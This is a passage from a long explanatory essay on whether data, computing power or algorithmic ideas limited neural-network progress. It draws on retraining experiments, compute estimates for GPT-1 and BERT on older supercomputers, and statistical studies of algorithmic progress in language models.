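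Each network received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its predicted distances between nearby parts of a chain matched the real ones. Some training sets were random samples, while others left out whole families of shapes.

| Training set | Protein chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | About 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | Over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the known fold types | About 6,400 | 0.68 |
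| A twentieth of the known fold types | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly spirals (alpha helices) | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mostly flat sheets (beta sheets) | 21,100 | 0.71 |

With under 8% of the structures, the network did almost as well as with all of them. The archive reached 10,000 entries around 2000, which suggests that enough structures may have existed some twenty years before AlphaFold 2. But many of the early entries were variants of the same proteins, and biologists had favored proteins that were useful to them or easy to study, so the early entries were not a random sample of today's. The last four rows of the table show how much a narrow selection can worsen the results. The network trained on 21,100 chains made mostly of sheets did clearly worse than the one trained on 10,000 random chains.

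The first AlphaFold, from 2018, had a median score of 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 that the new design reached with the smallest random sample of 1,000 chains. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the older program had trained on more than 100,000 chains, which would make the new design about 100 times as efficient with data. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, the first AlphaFold had only 29,427 training structures, so the factor would be closer to 30. The two scores also come from different sets of test proteins, so neither factor is reliable, though the improvement in design was clearly large.

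### The other data that AlphaFold needed

AlphaFold 2 learns from known protein shapes, but for each prediction it also needs the amino acid sequences of related proteins from other organisms, lined up position by position. If two positions far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes together with a change in the other. For example, some species might have a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at position 80, while others have the charges reversed. That pattern suggests that the two positions are close together in the folded protein.

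The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also compares positions in groups of three, because their distances have to be consistent with one another. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates, and the program feeds the result back into the network to refine it.

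These patterns appear only with enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and that having more than 100 improved it little. One of their sequence collections covered 2.2 billion proteins, including many from DNA that researchers had gathered from soil and seawater. Most of that collection came from databases released in 2017.

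DeepMind repeated its predictions for the 2020 contest proteins with some of the newer sequences removed, to see how much they contributed. Leaving out the 2.2-billion-protein collection lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and leaving out another collection of environmental DNA lowered it by 0.7. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1, because each collection covered most of what the other supplied. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few because they had few relatives in the older databases.

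So cheap DNA sequencing was important, but for most proteins AlphaFold 2 didn't need the newest collections. But in that test the network had already trained on the full set of sequences, and a network trained only on the databases of 2005 might have done much worse. Missing methods therefore can't explain the whole 49-year lag. The comparison with the other programs in the 2020 contest is much stronger evidence that methods mattered, because it holds the date fixed.

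### Hindsight and modern computers

All these experiments use methods that people had already found, often with larger datasets and faster machines. Karpathy knew that shifted images, dropout and AdamW usually help, but a researcher in 1989 would have had to find them among many ideas that don't. A re-run shows what the old data could support, which may be more than anyone at the time could have achieved with it.

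Karpathy could also test ideas much faster. The five versions in his first series took 209 passes through the training images, or about 14 minutes on his laptop if every pass took equally long. The same passes would have taken the Sun workstation 27 days, not counting the failed attempts and the runs on more data. He also had free software that computes gradients automatically, while the 1989 group relied on a simulator that Bottou and LeCun had written in 1988. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) writes that hardware and software tools have greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

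The same problem affects OpenFold. DeepMind developed AlphaFold 2 with the whole Protein Data Bank available, and could test each part of the design on thousands of proteins. The finished design learns well from 1,000 chains, but researchers with only 1,000 chains might never have found it. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold's full-size run also trained partly on 270,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, because repeating that step from scratch would have taken too much computation. Ahdritz and colleagues left the predicted structures out of their small-sample tests.

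The vintage models also relied on modern language models. TypewriterLM copies the design of Meta's Llama 3. Talkie learned to hold a conversation partly from Anthropic's Claude models, one of which rated its answers while another chatted with it. On a test by Luo and colleagues, talkie correctly identified and dated 2.9% of historical events before this kind of training and 34.5% after it. Much of that gain probably came from learning how to answer a question, but some knowledge could have come from Claude.

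Some modern text also got into the training data. Talkie's output reflects Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that began before 1913 and kept publishing. The library's records listed the whole series under its first year. Such leaks appeared for under 1% of the later events they asked about, and are unlikely to explain how well the models handle ordinary English.

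Computing power is harder to discount. Even *GPT-1905*, one of the smaller vintage models, was trained on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which came out in 2022.

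## Whether the computers of the time could have done it

A rough way to check whether researchers could have trained a modern network on older computers is to count the arithmetic operations in its training run and divide by the speed of those computers.

### Counting the operations

For a network that processes text, the usual rule is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), $N$ is the number of weights, or parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens the network processes in training, counting repeats. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the network computes its output. Backpropagation needs about four more operations per weight, because it computes how the error depends on both the weight and the number it multiplied. The rule leaves out some of the work in attention layers, and it doesn't fit convolutional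 networks, which use each weight many times per image.

With a fixed number of operations, twice as many weights leave room for half as many tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes a common way to find the best split, which combines the rule with a *scaling law*, a formula for how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

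The loss $L$ is the natural logarithm of perplexity. $E$ is the loss that no model can remove, the second term comes from having too few weights, and the third comes from having too little text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives $A \approx 406.4$, $B \approx 410.7$, $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$. With these values, ten times as much text cuts the third term nearly in half but leaves the second unchanged. Text and weights can therefore only partly substitute for each other.

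*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the constants from over 400 training runs and concluded that DeepMind's model Gopher should have been four times smaller and trained on four times as much text. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb.

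The ratio of tokens to weights is not very exact. For Chinchilla's budget, the rounded constants above give an optimal model of about 32 billion weights trained on 3 trillion tokens, or more than 90 tokens per weight. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the formula with newer code and got about 20 tokens per weight with each of three ways of counting the weights.

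### What size of model the old texts could feed

The table applies the ratio of 20 to the Penn Treebank and to Wikipedia at three dates, with each word counted as one token and a single pass through the text.

| Text | Words | Weights at 20 words each | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 930,000 | 46,500 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Wikipedia, January 2005 | 127 million | 6.4 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
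| Wikipedia, January 2010 | 1.8 billion | 90 million | 9.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Wikipedia, December 2025 | 5 billion | 250 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Training these models takes little computation. A 1990s workstation running 10 million operations a second could have trained the treebank model in about seven hours. A good desktop computer from 2005 could have trained the model for that year's Wikipedia in roughly a week, though GPT-1 had 18 times as many weights as that model.

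But the ratio is a poor guide to how large a network a small dataset can support. The best treebank LSTM of 2017 had 24 million weights, about 500 times the number in the table. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation when text is plentiful. When text is scarce but computation is plentiful, a larger network with dropout does better. Companies use more text per weight than the ratio suggests when they want a model that needs less computation to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per weight.

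The treebank is also far smaller than the data used in the original runs, which had at least 5 billion tokens. For 930,000 tokens the third term is 8.8 and $E$ is about 1.7, so the predicted loss is above 10 even for an infinitely large network. That is worse than random guessing among the treebank's 10,000 words, which gives 9.2, while the LSTM reached 4.1.

Repeated passes explain much of the difference between the ratio and actual practice. The $D$ in $6ND$ includes the text from every pass, while the $D$ in the scaling law means fresh text. A hundred passes take a hundred times as much computation as one, but they don't supply a hundred times as much information. GPT-1 had about 8 words of training text per weight, but it made 100 passes, so it processed over 800 words per weight. BERT's larger version had about 10 words of text per weight and made roughly 40 passes. Repetition let both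 models be larger than the ratio would give for their amount of text, with the extra computation making up for some of the missing text.

### GPT-1 in 2002 and BERT in 2005

GPT-1 has 117 million weights and made 100 passes through 0.98 billion words, so its training took about

$$6 \times (1.17 \times 10^{8}) \times (9.8 \times 10^{10}) \approx 6.9 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

OpenAI's own estimate is about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, based on eight GPUs running for a month at a third of their top speed. For the larger BERT, with 340 million weights and 40 passes through 3.3 billion words, the rule gives 2.7 × 10²⁰. That is probably too high, because BERT trained on shorter passages for most of its steps, which could reduce the total to about a third of that figure.

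Each supercomputer below was the fastest on the TOP500 list at the time. The laboratory is hypothetical and has 20 desktop computers, whose processor cores can each do four operations per clock cycle. Real programs rarely get near a computer's peak speed, so the last column assumes 30% of it.

| Model | Computer | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Time at peak | Time at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
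| GPT-1 | CM-5, 1993 | 0.13 | 17 years | 55 years |
| GPT-1 | Earth Simulator, 2002 | 41 | 19 days | 65 days |
| GPT-1 | 20 desktops, 2002 | 0.2 | 11 years | 36 years |
| BERT-large | BlueGene/L, late 2005 | 367 | 8 days | 28 days |
| BERT-large | 20 desktops, 2005 | 0.48 | 18 years | 59 years |

One computer in the world could have trained GPT-1 in about two months, sixteen years before OpenAI did. By late 2005, another could have trained BERT-large in about a month. It is less certain that there was enough text to train GPT-1, since enough free e-books were only just becoming available.

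Even 30% may be optimistic. GPT-1 adjusted its weights after every batch of 64 passages, and the Earth Simulator had 5,120 processors. Giving each processor its own passage would have left almost 99% of them idle, so programmers would have had to divide each passage's calculations among many processors or use much larger batches. On BlueGene/L, memory would have been a problem as well. With a standard training procedure, BERT-large needs about 5 gigabytes for its weights and the numbers used to update them, while each of the computer's 65,536 nodes had half a gigabyte. Researchers later found good ways around both problems, but in 2005 somebody would still have had to work them out.

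### Three meanings of "available"

The supercomputer estimates show only that enough computing power existed somewhere, not that researchers could afford it. The Earth Simulator cost about 60 billion yen. If that cost is spread over five years of operation, 65 days come to about 2 billion yen, or roughly $17 million at the time.

Price trends give a similar figure. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, estimates that computation has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. GPT-1's final training run in 2018 used eight GPUs for a month, or 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost about $6,000 at an assumed dollar per GPU-hour. In 2002, the same computation would have cost about 1,600 times as much, or $9 million. By this estimate the price fell below $100,000 around 2012, when a well-funded laboratory could have paid for it. The transformer appeared five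 years later, so a lack of ideas was probably the main obstacle to a model like GPT-1 in those last years.

Large companies had more computing power than laboratories, but not enough to train GPT-1 easily in the mid-2000s. One of the largest training clusters that Epoch AI lists dates from June 2007, when Google researchers used 1,500 machines and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a language model based on counting word sequences. GPT-1 needed about 50 times as much compute. A convolutional network trained on four GPUs in 2011 used 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-1's total. These figures are approximate, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report training compute directly.

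The third and most demanding meaning is that the computers had enough power for all the failed attempts that come before a method works. At 65 days each, 20 full-size attempts at GPT-1 would have occupied the Earth Simulator for more than three and a half years. Researchers can do most of their trials on smaller networks, but those trials add up too. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 training runs to tune one treebank LSTM. If each trial had used a hundredth of GPT-1's computation, 1,500 of them would have taken the Earth Simulator over two and a half years.

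People give up on methods that would have worked when they lack the computing power to test them. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reproduces a recollection by Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google. Around 1981, he heard Geoffrey Hinton speak about neural networks, and he and some fellow students wrote a program that solved two toy problems. On the first real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without settling on an answer, so they went back to their previous methods. Norvig guesses that a modern computer would have needed five seconds.

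### Hinton's four reasons

Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people for so long. According to Skynet Today's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning*, he said that labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong activation function. In a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he had put the shortfall at hundreds of times for data and thousands for computers. These figures are evidently rough, but they can be compared with actual cases.

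In most of these cases, the increase in labeled data was closer to hundreds of times than thousands. The ImageNet contest had 1.2 million labeled photos, about 165 times the number of zip-code digits used in 1989 and 20 times the number of training images in MNIST. Switchboard's 309 hours of speech were about 100 times TIMIT's three hours, though the 5,870 hours that Google labeled automatically were nearly 2,000 times as much. A shortage of data can't have been the whole problem on TIMIT and MNIST, because later networks set records with the original examples. The shortage of labels mattered much less for language models, which learn mostly from plain text.

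The claim about computers depends even more on the task and the year. LeCun puts typical research workstations of the 1990s at 10 million operations a second. He suggests that backpropagation became practical in the late 1980s because workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps, or 2 million operations, a second. AlexNet used two GPUs that could each do over a trillion. Together, they were at least 200,000 times as fast as the 1990s workstation and a million times as fast as the late-1980s one. GPT-1's eight GPUs were about ten million times as fast as the 1990s workstation. For handwritten digits, "thousands" is closer, since the record networks of 2010 needed at least 2,400 times as many weight updates as LeNet-5.

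The last two reasons are about ideas, and fixing either problem didn't require a faster computer once someone knew how. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio examined both in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2010) and found that the sigmoid is unsuited to deep networks with random starting weights. Its outputs are always positive and average well above zero, which can push the last hidden layer onto the flat part of the curve, where gradients nearly vanish.

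A better activation function was already available. Schmidhuber dates rectified linear units to 1969, about forty years before they became common in deep networks, and in 1998 LeNet-5 used a steeper curve centered on zero instead of the sigmoid. Researchers did not know how much such details mattered. They could have found out with small experiments on the computers of the 1990s, but comparing many deep networks would have been slow, and few people thought it worth the effort.

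### How much credit the participants give to hardware

In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton calls the growth of computing power "the deciding factor". He mentions large labeled datasets alongside it and describes dropout, pretraining and rectified linear units as "a few technical advances". He adds that computing power isn't much use if it is inconvenient, which is a good reason not to count the Earth Simulator as available to neural-network researchers.

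Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, attributes the MNIST record his group set in 2010 mainly to a fast GPU program. He points out that most of the networks that had won contests since 2009 used adaptations of an algorithm over 40 years old. He acknowledges a possible conflict of interest in writing this history. His timeline also contains evidence that the old algorithm needed new designs as well as new machines. His student Sepp Hochreiter identified the problem of vanishing gradients in 1991, and the LSTM, designed to overcome it, followed in 1997.

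LeCun blames the decline of neural networks in the mid-1990s on slow computers, the small number of tasks for which large labeled datasets were worth collecting, the effort of writing neural-network software and institutions' reluctance to share it. He credits the revival around 2013 to better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and free software. In his account, the first three produced the record results, and free software let other groups reproduce them.

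LeCun's explanation seems the most plausible of the three, because what had been missing differed from one dataset to another. Extra layers made the biggest difference on Switchboard, for example, while the 2010 MNIST record depended on a GPU. All three men helped develop neural networks, and blaming slow computers has an obvious appeal for them because it implies that their ideas had been right all along.

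### Fashion and software

Nobody would have given a neural-network group two months on the Earth Simulator, because it was built for climate and earth science, and by 2002 most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks. In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, the leading advocate of support vector machines, bet that nobody would be using large networks trained by backpropagation by 2005.

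Hinton recalls that a leading conference turned down one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. Around 2009, a reviewer for a different conference wrote that neural network papers had no place there. A computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group even though its method beat the best existing results. One reviewer objected that the paper offered no insight into vision because the network had learned everything. These stories come from the side that turned out to be right, and reviewers reject good papers in every field. But practical success didn't bring researchers back, even though LeCun's convolutional networks were reading 10% to 20% of all US bank checks by the late 1990s.

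Some of the skepticism was reasonable, given the results researchers could get at the time. Support vector machines came close to the best networks on MNIST, had a better theory and took less skill to use. Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, concedes that other methods worked better on the modest datasets of the 1990s. The skeptics' main mistake was assuming that the ranking would stay the same with more data and faster computers.

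Once most groups had left, the lack of interest itself slowed progress. Fewer people ran experiments, so researchers learned less about starting weights and activation functions, and the poor results seemed to confirm that deep networks couldn't be trained. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped break this cycle in 2004 by funding a small program under Hinton. The funding was modest, which suggests that a few people with time to experiment were more useful at that stage than a very large computer.

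Software was also hard to get. Norvig's group had found none to download, and Bell Labs did not release LeCun and Bottou's simulator as open source until 2002, when few people wanted it. AlexNet's developers published their code, and LeCun writes that within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks.

Funding came quickly once opinion of neural networks changed. Skynet Today describes a Google project from about the same time that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion weights on images from YouTube videos. Google had already used 1,500 machines for its word-counting model in 2007, so at the largest companies, doubts about neural networks, as well as the price of computing power, had limited how much was used to train them.

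### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also affect which ideas people believe in. Hooker (2020) uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run side by side. This put them at a disadvantage on ordinary processors, which do a few operations at a time. They later gained an advantage from GPUs, which can do many at once and which companies developed for video games. Hooker argues that such mismatches can delay progress for decades, because a good idea looks bad on unsuitable hardware.

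Capsule networks, which try to represent how the parts of an object fit together, may be a more recent example of a method held back by hardware. *Learning with Capsules* (2022) cites a version that needed about a quarter of the operations and a sixteenth of the weights of a comparable convolutional network. It still ran much more slowly, because GPUs and standard software are built around other kinds of calculation. One weakness of counting FLOP, then, is that two methods with the same count can take very different amounts of time.

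The main difficulty with the argument, as Hooker concedes, is that nobody can observe what would have happened on other hardware. Capsule networks might have failed even on ideal chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also points out that hardware can speed up progress by concentrating effort on methods that already run well. And suitability for hardware isn't purely luck, because parallel multiplication is efficient partly for physical reasons, which gives a method that relies on it a real advantage.

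The history of specialized chips is harder to reconcile with a pure lottery. Around 1990, LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs built a chip called ANNA that ran convolutional networks about 500 times faster than the best workstations. It was made for running trained networks and had too little numerical precision for ordinary training. Bell Labs eventually dropped it in favor of more flexible processors. Thinking Machines, which made the CM-5, had also designed its first computer with neural networks in mind, but the right kind of hardware was not enough while it was still far too slow. In an oral history published by Web of Stories, a founder of the company recalls that people did try neural networks on that computer, but that it was still "thousands of times too slow".

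The size of the GPU's contribution can be estimated from the price trend. The speedup was about 40-fold for the digit networks of 2010, and a 2009 study that Skynet Today cites reported a factor of up to 70. If computation gets ten times cheaper every five years, a 40-fold gain is worth

$$5 \times \log_{10} 40 \approx 8 \text{ years}$$

and a 70-fold gain is worth about nine. Ordinary processors might have taken longer than that to catch up, because their speed was growing more slowly by then and GPUs account for part of Schmidhuber's trend. Even so, the lucky match between neural networks and video-game hardware probably explains about a decade of the timing. It can't explain most of the gap between the first good results with backpropagation in the 1980s and AlexNet in 2012, when computers of every kind were becoming thousands of times faster.

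## Statistical estimates of what data, compute and ideas contributed

Growth accounting is economists' standard method for estimating how much each input contributed to economic growth. They measure how much an economy's labor and capital grew, calculate how much extra output that growth should have produced, and attribute the rest to better technology. AI researchers use a similar method. They gather many models scored on the same test and fit a formula that relates each model's score to its size, amount of training data and date. They call the part explained by the date "algorithmic progress", but it includes everything that improved over time and isn't in the formula, such as data quality.

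Credit is hard to divide when the inputs interact. Karpathy's copy of the 1989 digit network made 82 errors, and modern methods plus seven times the data cut that to 24. The methods removed 50 errors if added before the extra data but only 30 if added after it, for an average of 40. The data removed 28 if added first and 8 if added second, for an average of 18. Game theorists call such an average over all possible orders a *Shapley value*. By this measure, the methods account for 69% of the improvement.

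An input's share of the credit depends on how much it grew as well as on how much each increase helped, so an input with a large share wasn't necessarily the binding constraint. One that grew a millionfold can account for most of the progress even if each doubling did little. The binding constraint could even be an input that gets no credit because nobody increased it, though a small increase would have helped more than anything else.

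### Compute needed for a fixed score

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used a simpler method that needs no fitted formula. They retrained well-known image networks on ImageNet and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 15 months. Doubling computer speed every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, would have given only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

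All these networks learned from the same photos, so a better dataset can't explain the gain. But the gain applies to only one task and one target score. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Hernandez and Brown finding that, on English-to-French translation, a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 network.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

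Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models. They collected over 400 models tested on the Penn Treebank or on two sets of Wikipedia articles, and had enough information to use 231 of them. The main analysis included at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

Their formula is a scaling law with the date added:

$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

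Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the amount of training text and $Y$ the year. The rates $a$ and $b$ describe how quickly later models get more out of each weight and each word. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so reductions in the two multiply. If the required number of weights halved every 24 months and the required text every 12, the required compute would halve every 8 months.

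Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Averaging over the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval. They used this second figure to estimate a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed somewhat more than algorithms did.

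The estimated 22,000-fold gain is very uncertain because small differences in the halving time compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a 190-fold gain, while 4.5 months gives a 17-million-fold gain. Ho and colleagues also note that no pair of models in their sample shows a gain close to 22,000-fold.

They used Shapley values to split the improvement between pairs of models.

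| Models compared | Larger networks | More text | Better use of weights | Better use of text, or better text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2020) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |

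Ho and colleagues count the first two columns together as "compute scaling" and conclude that it produced 60% to 95% of the gains. Separating the columns is better for judging whether data came first. More text accounted for about a third of the gains between 2012 and GPT-3, and nearly half in two of the shorter steps. But huge amounts of web text had been available for years, so "more text" often means text that researchers now had enough compute to process.

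The split also depends on the strong assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. In practice, the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the formula can't easily separate the two advantages. Ho later discussed this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The economist Parker Whitfill had calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho called his critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

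Other estimates don't settle the matter, because the error bars on those Ho collected stretch from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. One simple method tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given score, but its estimates can be far off when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after the similar Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a gain of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, per year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once training on feedback and reasoning is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

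### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues treated progress as equally valuable on small and large computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older ones, including the activation function and the rule for turning gradients into steps. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the total reduction from the LSTM to the modern transformer was only a factor of 7.9. The total was smaller evidently because the benefits of some improvements overlapped.

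The group then trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between weights and text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6.

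If this is right, much of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to a stream of new ideas came from using one or two ideas on ever larger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the growing advantage of a single improvement looks like a series of further improvements. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a *mixture-of-experts* transformer, which uses only part of its weights for each word. It seems to get 63% more efficient every year as budgets grow when compared with an LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

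The newer ideas save far less compute at the scale of old computers than at modern scale. An LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to reach the loss that a modern transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP. A 1990s workstation doing 10 million operations a second would have taken about three years to reach that loss with the transformer and 25 years with the LSTM.

This result doesn't carry over to small datasets such as the Penn Treebank. Gundlach and colleagues used plentiful web text and turned off dropout in the LSTM, because a network has little chance to memorize text that is rarely repeated in training. On the treebank, dropout was one of the most useful ideas of its decade. Measuring only the compute saved on abundant data can make a method that gets more from scarce data look worthless.

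The large-scale figure also relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. This is plausible because the LSTM had also looked worse than newer designs on the treebank until Melis and colleagues tuned it carefully.

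*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of scale dependence in one line:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

In this formula from the 2026 paper, $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With 5 units of compute, capability is 25 whether the algorithms rate 10 or 100. With 50 units, it is 500 with the worse algorithms and 2,500 with the better ones. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found ideas suited to large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If computing power had stalled in 1995, they might have put more effort into ideas that worked on small machines.

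### Better algorithms or better data

Ho and colleagues could not tell whether later models needed less text because they used it better or because the text was better. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for the second explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers had moved from raw web pages to filtered text and *synthetic* text, which other models write. Epoch AI adds that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to matter more by 2025, including the adoption of a new optimizer, Muon.

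Learning from another model's output can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But the 3% excludes BERT's own training, which DistilBERT depended on, so this kind of data partly represents compute used earlier.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of better data and better methods by experiment. They combined seven published recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models on these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Over the period, better text reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

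These numbers seem to contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who took their estimate of the gain from better data from other studies.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | LSTM | GPT-2, already a transformer |
| Compute | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Measure | Loss on unseen text | Answers to test questions |
| Gain from better models and training | 3,360-fold | 3.7-fold |
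| Gain from better data | Up to 3-fold | 12.0-fold |

Estimates of how much models contributed differ mostly because they have different starting points. Patel and Han's comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, and they chose the best balance of model size and training text for every combination. Without the gains from the transformer and from that balancing, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is a factor of 2.6, close to Patel and Han's 3.7.

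The gap on data is harder to explain. Gundlach and colleagues base their factor of three on a study that found most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, though the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. The choice of test probably matters too. Filters often favor clear, informative pages, which should help a model answer school-style questions more than they help it predict ordinary text. Patel and Han say that programming tests would have given very different numbers.

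Patel and Han's two gains, from better text and better recipes, also overlap. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the reported combined gain is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This smaller saving in compute suggests that better text and better recipes are partly substitutes, at least for models this small. Patel and Han nevertheless concluded that the gains were mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and text explained 88% of the differences in test scores.

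Calling the 12-fold gain "data" is questionable. Most of the newer collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers got these gains by learning which pages to keep, in some cases by training a program to predict which text would improve a model. In the terms used for MNIST and TIMIT, each selection is a new dataset made from old raw material, and knowing how to make it was an idea.

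Patel and Han also warn against treating the work on models as unimportant. Much of it made larger training runs possible by preventing gradients from exploding or memory from running out, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to show much of that benefit. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

### How much current methods leave unused

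A direct way to test whether a model could learn more from a dataset is to keep the dataset fixed and stop limiting compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues did this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) with 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the size of the English Wikipedia in 2005. They started with the usual approach to scarce text, which is to make the network larger and repeat the text several times. Beyond a certain point, both made the results worse because the network memorized its examples. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

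The group first tried stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step and so discourages memorizing. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance kept improving as networks got larger. The group then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, much as Cireşan's group had done with its committees for MNIST.

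| Method, 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Perplexity | Text the usual method would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3.75 | 42.5 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 30.9 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and many networks | 3.17 | 23.8 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two losses are estimates for infinitely large networks, and the last also assumes infinitely many of them. The group's best measured result came from five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, and the usual methods would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. The advantage held for every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. So the usual methods of 2025 left well over half of the value of a small text collection unused, and better methods may find more.

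Neither change was new. Researchers had already used both weight decay and network averaging on the Penn Treebank, where text was scarce. They had less reason to push these methods this far once the web supplied more text than their computers could process. Kim and colleagues expect scarcity to return, because training compute grows about fourfold a year while the amount of web text grows by 3%.

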